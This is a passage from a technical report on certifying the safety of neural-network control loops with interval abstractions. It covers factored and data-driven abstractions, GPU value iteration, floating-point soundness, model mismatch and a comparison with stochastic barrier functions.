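Schnitzer and colleagues study the same kind of product-form uncertainty in finite decision processes, which they call robust factored MDPs. They prove that the worst case always occurs at a product of corners of the axes' ambiguity sets. In the small example, it is therefore enough to try the four combinations of p = 0.2 or 0.6 and q = 0.1 or 0.3. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of slices, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical.

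They therefore replace each product of two probabilities with a new variable and constrain it with the four inequalities of the McCormick envelope, which is also used to bound products in nonlinear dynamics. This turns the inner problem into a linear program, which returns the exact 0.26 in the small example. On seven benchmarks, the linear programs matched the exact results to the reported precision, while multiplying the intervals gave results that were 8 to 36 per cent off. On a drone model with 262,144 states, the exact method took 2,126 seconds, the linear programs 191 and multiplying the intervals 90.

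However, the drone model has about 83 transitions per state, while a cell in an abstraction with Gaussian noise can reach thousands or millions of others. Every linear program needs a variable and at least four constraints for each successor. The recursion of Mathiesen and colleagues gives looser bounds but needs only sorting, so it suits such abstractions better. The linear programs may be worth the extra computation on models with few successors per cell.

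*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* builds decoupled models from observed transitions when the dynamics and noise distribution are unknown. The method requires limits on how fast each coordinate of the next state can change with the current state and the control. For each observed transition, it uses these limits to enclose the next states of all points in the cell under the same noise. It then counts, for each axis, how often the enclosure lies inside a slice and how often it touches the slice. Confidence intervals computed from these counts bound the transition probabilities, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 0.95.

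Working axis by axis helps because an enclosure often lies inside a slice on one axis even when it does not lie inside a single cell. It also leaves fewer probabilities to estimate, so each interval can use a larger share of the allowed 5 per cent chance of error. For a robot with four state variables, 810,000 cells and nine actions, the paper's sample-size formula implies that the decoupled model needs about 27 per cent fewer samples for intervals of the same width.

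| System | Samples per cell and action | Lower bound, ordinary IMDP | Lower bound, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 3 variables, 125,000 cells | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 |
| | 5,000 | 0.563 | 0.760 |
| | 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Planar robot, 4 variables, 810,000 cells | 1,000 | out of memory | 0.502 |
| | 5,000 | out of memory | 0.788 |
| | 25,000 | out of memory | 0.868 |

The experiments ran on a laptop with 18 GB of memory. The robot's table took 3.4 GB in decoupled form and would have taken 80 GB, or 23.6 times as much, as an ordinary IMDP. The formula mⁿ⁻¹/n gives a saving of 6,750 times for 30 slices per axis. The measured saving is smaller because both programs store sparse tables and the robot can reach only a small part of the region in one step. None of the five test systems contains a neural network.

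The set-valued models of Gracia and Lahijanian also tighten the bounds, but their lists of cells lengthen as variables are added.

### Value iteration on graphics processors

Value iteration updates each cell independently of the others, so it suits graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple operations at once. The greedy step itself looks sequential, since each successor receives what the earlier ones have left over. *IntervalMDP.jl* shows how to run it in parallel as well. Let R be the probability mass that remains after every successor has received its lower bound, and let a successor's gap be its upper bound minus its lower bound. After sorting, each successor receives an extra

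min(gap, max(R − sum of the gaps before it, 0)).

A graphics processor can compute all the running sums in a number of parallel rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of successors. It can then compute each successor's share independently. Sorting also runs in parallel and takes about 200 rounds for a million successors.

On the largest of 35 test models, with tens of millions of transitions and a horizon of 200 steps, one package took 30 seconds on a GPU and 372 seconds on a CPU. PRISM took 1,235 seconds and bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds.

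Graphics processors usually have less memory than the main processor can use, so the paper recommends sparse tables. The card in these tests had 6 GB. It could not have held the 17 GB full interval table for five variables with eight slices each, but it could have held the seven-dimensional decoupled model, which takes 2.3 GB. Mathiesen and colleagues ran all their experiments on ordinary processors. If the recursion sped up by the same factor of 12, the seven-dimensional benchmark would take about 20 minutes instead of 4 hours. The seventh variable multiplied the time by 39, so this speed-up would not make up for adding one variable.

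## Checking a result before relying on it

A certificate might give a probability of at least 0.95 that a neural control loop stays safe for ten steps. This bound can be wrong if the program that computed it has a bug, and it may not hold for the real machine if the model doesn't match it. The checks below cover both problems, starting with one that needs only a simulator.

### Simulating from random cells

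One way to check the bounds is to simulate many runs from each of several randomly chosen cells and count the runs that stay safe. The simulator must use the same f and the same noise as the abstraction. For each cell, the fraction of safe runs should lie between the lower and upper bounds, apart from sampling error. If every run starts at a new random point in the cell, the fraction estimates an average, which can hide a corner where the probability of staying safe falls outside the bounds, so it is worth adding separate batches from a few corners.

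For a true probability p, the fraction from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.0022 for p = 0.95 and 10,000 runs. A reasonable rule raises an alarm if the fraction is more than three standard errors below the certified bound. To catch a false certificate of 0.95 in 95 per cent of cases, this rule needs about

n = ((3√(0.95 × 0.05) + 1.645√(p(1 − p))) / (0.95 − p))² runs.

The test needs about 11,000 runs if the true probability is 0.94, but about a million if it is 0.949. Even when the certificate is correct, the test can raise a false alarm in up to 0.135 per cent of cells, so testing 1,000 cells may produce one or two. Repeating the test on those cells with new random numbers shows whether the alarms were real.

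Simulation is a weak check on very small failure probabilities. If a certificate bounds the probability of failure at one in a million, supporting that bound with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million runs without a failure, and those runs cover only one starting state.

If the fraction is still outside the bounds after a repeat, the program or the simulator contains a mistake, because the soundness theorem has no exceptions for the modelled loop. Likely causes are a variance entered as a standard deviation, input scaling that only one of the two programs applies, a horizon that is off by one step, and cells that straddle the edge of a goal. A fraction well inside the bounds does not indicate a mistake. If its distance from the lower bound stays large however many runs the engineer adds, the bounds are loose for one of the reasons given earlier.

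Loose bounds also weaken the test, since simulated values can fall between them even when the program has a large mistake. Even narrow bounds can pass by luck. Suppose a program computes the running example's transition probabilities only at the centre of each cell and reports a ten-step safety probability of 0.935 from cell B. The true value is between 0.936 and 0.943, so a simulation from B does not contradict the lower bound. From cell A the program reports 0.907, and the mistake shows up only in runs that start near x = −1.5, where the true value is about 0.87.

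A sharper test checks one step at a time. For known Gaussian noise, the formula for T(q' | x) gives the exact probability of landing in q' from any point x, so the test has no sampling error. The engineer evaluates the formula at random points and corners of a cell and checks that every value lies in the interval for that transition. In the faulty program, the interval for moving from A to the sink is the single number 0.023, but the formula gives 0.067 at x = −1.5.

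### Rounding, row sums and stopping rules

Bound propagation programs compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. A careful program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that they enclose the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. But the deployed controller does not use exact arithmetic either, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on the exact network need not hold for the deployed one.

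The order of additions can change a floating-point result. In double precision with rounding towards minus infinity, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the machine's precision or order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

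In an ordinary controller, rounding errors are tiny and, because of the noise, barely change the landing probabilities. By the 0.4d/σ rule, an error of 0.000001 in the running example's next-state mean changes any landing probability by less than 0.000001 per step. Widening every enclosure by a bound on the rounding error accounts for it. With discrete actions, an abstraction should treat an action as undecided if the bounds rule it out by less than the possible rounding error. A small margin does not protect against behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a network. For that, the analysis has to cover the deployment machine's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic with a bounded rounding error as one way to do this.

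Rounding can also make the Gaussian integrals unsound. A landing probability is the difference between two values of Φ. For a target between nine and ten standard deviations above the mean, both values round to 1 in double precision, so the program returns 0 instead of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. In single precision, this happens beyond about 5.4 standard deviations. The upper bound is then unsound, though 0 is still a valid lower bound. Computing Φ(−9) − Φ(−10) instead gives the same probability without this loss of precision.

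Rounding can also break the rule that each row's lower bounds add up to at most 1 and its upper bounds to at least 1. In row C of the running example, the exact probabilities add up to 1, but the rounded values 0.157, 0.683, 0.157 and 0.0027 add up to 0.9997. If a program uses these values as both lower and upper bounds, no distribution fits the row, and the greedy step cannot place the remaining 0.0003 of probability. A program that computes the probability of staying safe then counts this remainder as failure, while one that computes the probability of reaching the sink counts it as safe and so reports too little risk. Rounding outwards, to [0.157, 0.158], [0.682, 0.683], [0.157, 0.158] and [0.0026, 0.0027], repairs the row.

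A row can pass this test and still be wrong. The faulty row for A, computed at the centre of the cell, contains the probabilities 0.477, 0.477, 0.023 and 0.023, which add up to exactly 1. Rounding error can also make the sum unreliable when a row is long. On the grid with seven variables and eight slices per axis, a row has 2.1 million entries. Adding them one after another has a worst-case error of 0.125 in single precision, compared with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision.

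For a requirement without a time limit, the engineer should check which stopping rule the solver used. Ordinary value iteration can stop arbitrarily far from the answer, and interval iteration avoids this. Published pseudocode and implementations of sound algorithms may still contain mistakes. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode of one replacement for value iteration has an omission that shows up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. An implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards diverged on some inputs.

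Kohlen and colleagues proved their own solver correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covers everything from the mathematical definition to the low-level code, including directed rounding, and the solver is competitive in speed with existing tools. It handles ordinary Markov decision processes, but not those with interval transition probabilities. For an interval chain, a practical substitute is to solve the same table with two independent tools and compare the results.

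### Which system the certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the modelled dynamics and the assumed noise. If the model is an NNDM, the certificate covers the trained network plus noise, not the physical system (the plant) that the network imitates. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the mismatch between a learned model and the true system is still hard to quantify.

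*Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (Ten Voorde, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests how far results for such a model carry over. The system has four state variables. A conventional controller keeps the pendulum upright, and a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons learns to predict the closed loop's state 0.1 seconds later. The thesis uses the spread of the network's prediction errors on test data as the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. CROWN then bounds the network's output on each of 25,600 cells. The state must reach a target region within 20 steps without leaving the region under study.

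| State variable | Assumed noise (standard deviation) | Typical prediction error on test data | Cell width | Cell width in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position (m) | 0.0014 | 0.0019 | 0.0625 | 46 |
| Pendulum angle (rad) | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 0.06 | 27 |
| Cart velocity (m/s) | 0.0065 | 0.0079 | 0.45 | 69 |
| Angular velocity (rad/s) | 0.0143 | 0.0164 | 0.6 | 42 |

In a slice of the grid where both velocities are close to zero, Ten Voorde's abstraction certified no cells at the 0.95 threshold, although simulation from 2,048 starting states per cell gave success rates near 1.0 in many of them. The thesis points to CROWN's loose enclosures for position and angle. Cell size may be another cause, since cells 27 to 69 noise standard deviations wide produce transition intervals close to [0, 1]. A more accurate network makes this worse, because smaller prediction errors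 mean less noise, which requires smaller cells.

The network and the simulated plant had nearly the same success rate in every cell of the slice. This is good evidence that the network is a faithful model for this task, but it comes from sampling and has no guarantee. The thesis also had no positive certificate, so it could not test whether one would transfer to the plant. The simulated plant is a set of differential equations with smoothed friction and parameters based on a laboratory setup. The thesis did not test the physical pendulum.

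Prediction errors are treated as noise, with assumed standard deviations 13 to 28 per cent below the typical (root-mean-square) errors in the table. Part of the difference may be a constant bias, which a standard deviation leaves out and zero-mean noise cannot represent. More importantly, a network makes the same error each time the loop visits a given state, so its errors can push the loop in the same direction step after step, whereas independent noise tends to average out.

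It is safer to add the model error to the enclosure than to the noise. If the engineer knows that the network's prediction is never off by more than ε, widening every enclosure by ε on each side gives a certificate that also holds for the plant. In the running example, an error of up to 0.05 widens the enclosure for cell B from [−0.25, 0.25] to [−0.3, 0.3], and the largest one-step probability of leaving the region rises from 0.0064 to 0.0084. Finding an ε that holds at every state is difficult, because test data show the error only at the sampled states.

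### Abstractions built from data

Another approach estimates the transition intervals directly from observations, without an explicit model of the noise. The certificate then has a confidence level as well as a probability. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) assume known linear dynamics and additive noise whose distribution is unknown. An action steers every state of a cell to the same target point, and the noise then moves the state away from it, so all states of the cell share one distribution over the next cells. The method adds recorded noise samples to the target point, counts how many land in each cell, and converts the counts into probability intervals. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the noise in operation.

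*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. Its software tool, of the same name, needs a simulator that it can restart from any state and a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds the factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step under the same noise. Like the data-driven factored abstractions described earlier, the tool encloses the next states of a whole cell around each observed next state, then counts how many enclosures lie inside each target and how many touch it. Every simulation starts at the cell's centre, and each enclosure is a ball whose radius is L times the distance from the centre to the cell's farthest point. The Clopper–Pearson formula, which gives an exact confidence interval for a proportion, turns the two counts into lower and upper bounds on the transition probability.

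Each interval may be wrong with a small probability. To keep the total risk at β = 0.001, DARSY divides β by the number of intervals. Its pendulum benchmark with triangular noise has about 5.2 million, so each may be wrong with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the intervals wide. A target that no ball touches in 1,000 samples still gets an upper bound of 0.023, which falls to 0.00023 with 100,000 samples. To limit this widening, DARSY uses a first batch of samples to choose the plausible targets and sends the remaining probability to the sink. The certified lower bound on the probability of success for this benchmark is 0.416 with 1,000 samples per cell and action and 0.992 with 100,000. In simulation, the controller succeeded in all 1,000 runs in both cases.

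More data do not improve the lower bound when the finite model is what limits it. For a temperature model with one state variable, Badings and colleagues found a lower bound of 0.000 even with 100,000 samples. A finite model that also bounds the probability of landing in blocks of cells gave a lower bound of 0.738 with the same number of samples.

A result from such a tool reads "with confidence 99.9 per cent, the loop succeeds with probability at least 0.95". The 0.95 refers to runs of the loop, and the 99.9 per cent refers to the data. If many teams collected fresh data and repeated the procedure, at most one in a thousand would obtain an invalid certificate. Selective reporting increases this risk. A team that repeats the procedure ten times and publishes the best result may be wrong with a probability of up to 1 per cent. A team that keeps collecting data until the bound reaches the threshold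 must divide the allowed risk among its attempts.

The confidence level does not account for the chance that an assumption is false. If the assumed Lipschitz constant is too small, the balls miss some next states, and the output does not show the error. A controller that switches between discrete actions makes the closed loop discontinuous, so the loop as a whole has no Lipschitz constant. A certificate computed from simulator data applies only to that simulator. The same method can use measurements from the real plant if they meet the same conditions.

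### Comparing with a barrier function

A stochastic barrier function bounds the same safety probability by a different route, so it can serve as a cross-check. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that both methods approximate the recursion for the safety probability, written for the probability r(x, k) = 1 − p(x, k) of leaving S within k steps. Both replace r with a function that is at least as large and easier to compute:

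- An abstraction uses a function that is constant on each cell. In every round, it takes the worst value that any point of the cell could have.
- A barrier method starts with a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 outside S. It replaces all the rounds with a single number β, the largest expected increase of B in one step from any state in S.

If η is the largest value of B among the starting states, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least 1 − (η + βN).

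For the running example, B(x) = (x/1.5)⁴ is a valid barrier. The expected increase in B(x) is largest at x = −0.45, where it is 0.0444. The largest value of B(x) on cell B is (0.5/1.5)⁴ = 0.0123. The safety probability from this cell is therefore at least 0.899 for two steps and 0.543 for ten. The interval chain with three cells gives 0.969 and 0.739. The barrier's bounds are lower because they add the largest expected increase at every step, as if the loop were always at x = −0.45.

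Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the methods over ten steps of the loop x' = x + v from the start of the report. The true safety probability is 0.9884.

| Method | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|
| Barrier: 0 inside S and 1 outside | 0 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
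| Barrier: neural network, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 |
| Interval chain, cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 |
| Interval chain, cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |

The first barrier fails because a state at the edge of S leaves S with probability 0.5, so β is 0.5 and the bound is useless after two steps. Raising the polynomial degree beyond 12 doesn't help, because the single number β must still cover every state in S. The coarse interval chain gives a worse bound than most of the barriers, but refining the grid moves its bound towards the true value. Only the fine grid would support a certificate of 0.95.

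A barrier is better when the dynamics are linear or polynomial, the required probability is modest and the horizon is short, since a single optimisation then replaces the grid. An abstraction is better when the threshold is close to the true probability, when the engineer needs an upper bound or a separate result for each starting cell, or when the task is given as a temporal logic formula. Both methods need more computation as the dimension grows. A polynomial barrier of degree 4 in seven variables has 330 coefficients, and one of degree 12 has 50,388.

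The barrier method loses part of its advantage with a neural controller, because the program has to prove that B has the required properties for a loop that contains a network. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use a neural network as the barrier and verify it with CROWN. On a vehicle model they certified a safety probability of 87 per cent, where polynomial barriers gave 0 per cent or ran out of computing resources. Their verification still divides the state space into cells, 320 by 320 in one two-variable example. Unlike an abstraction, it needs no table of transitions between cells, so its memory use grows with the number of cells rather than the number of pairs of cells.

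For a fixed loop, a barrier's lower bound should not exceed the abstraction's upper bound. If it does, one of the programs has a mistake. If the bounds are consistent, the higher of the two lower bounds is valid. A failed search for a barrier is not evidence against the certificate, because it allows no conclusion about safety, as Samari and colleagues point out. If both programs use the same bound propagation library, an error in it can affect both results, so the comparison is more informative when they use different verifiers.
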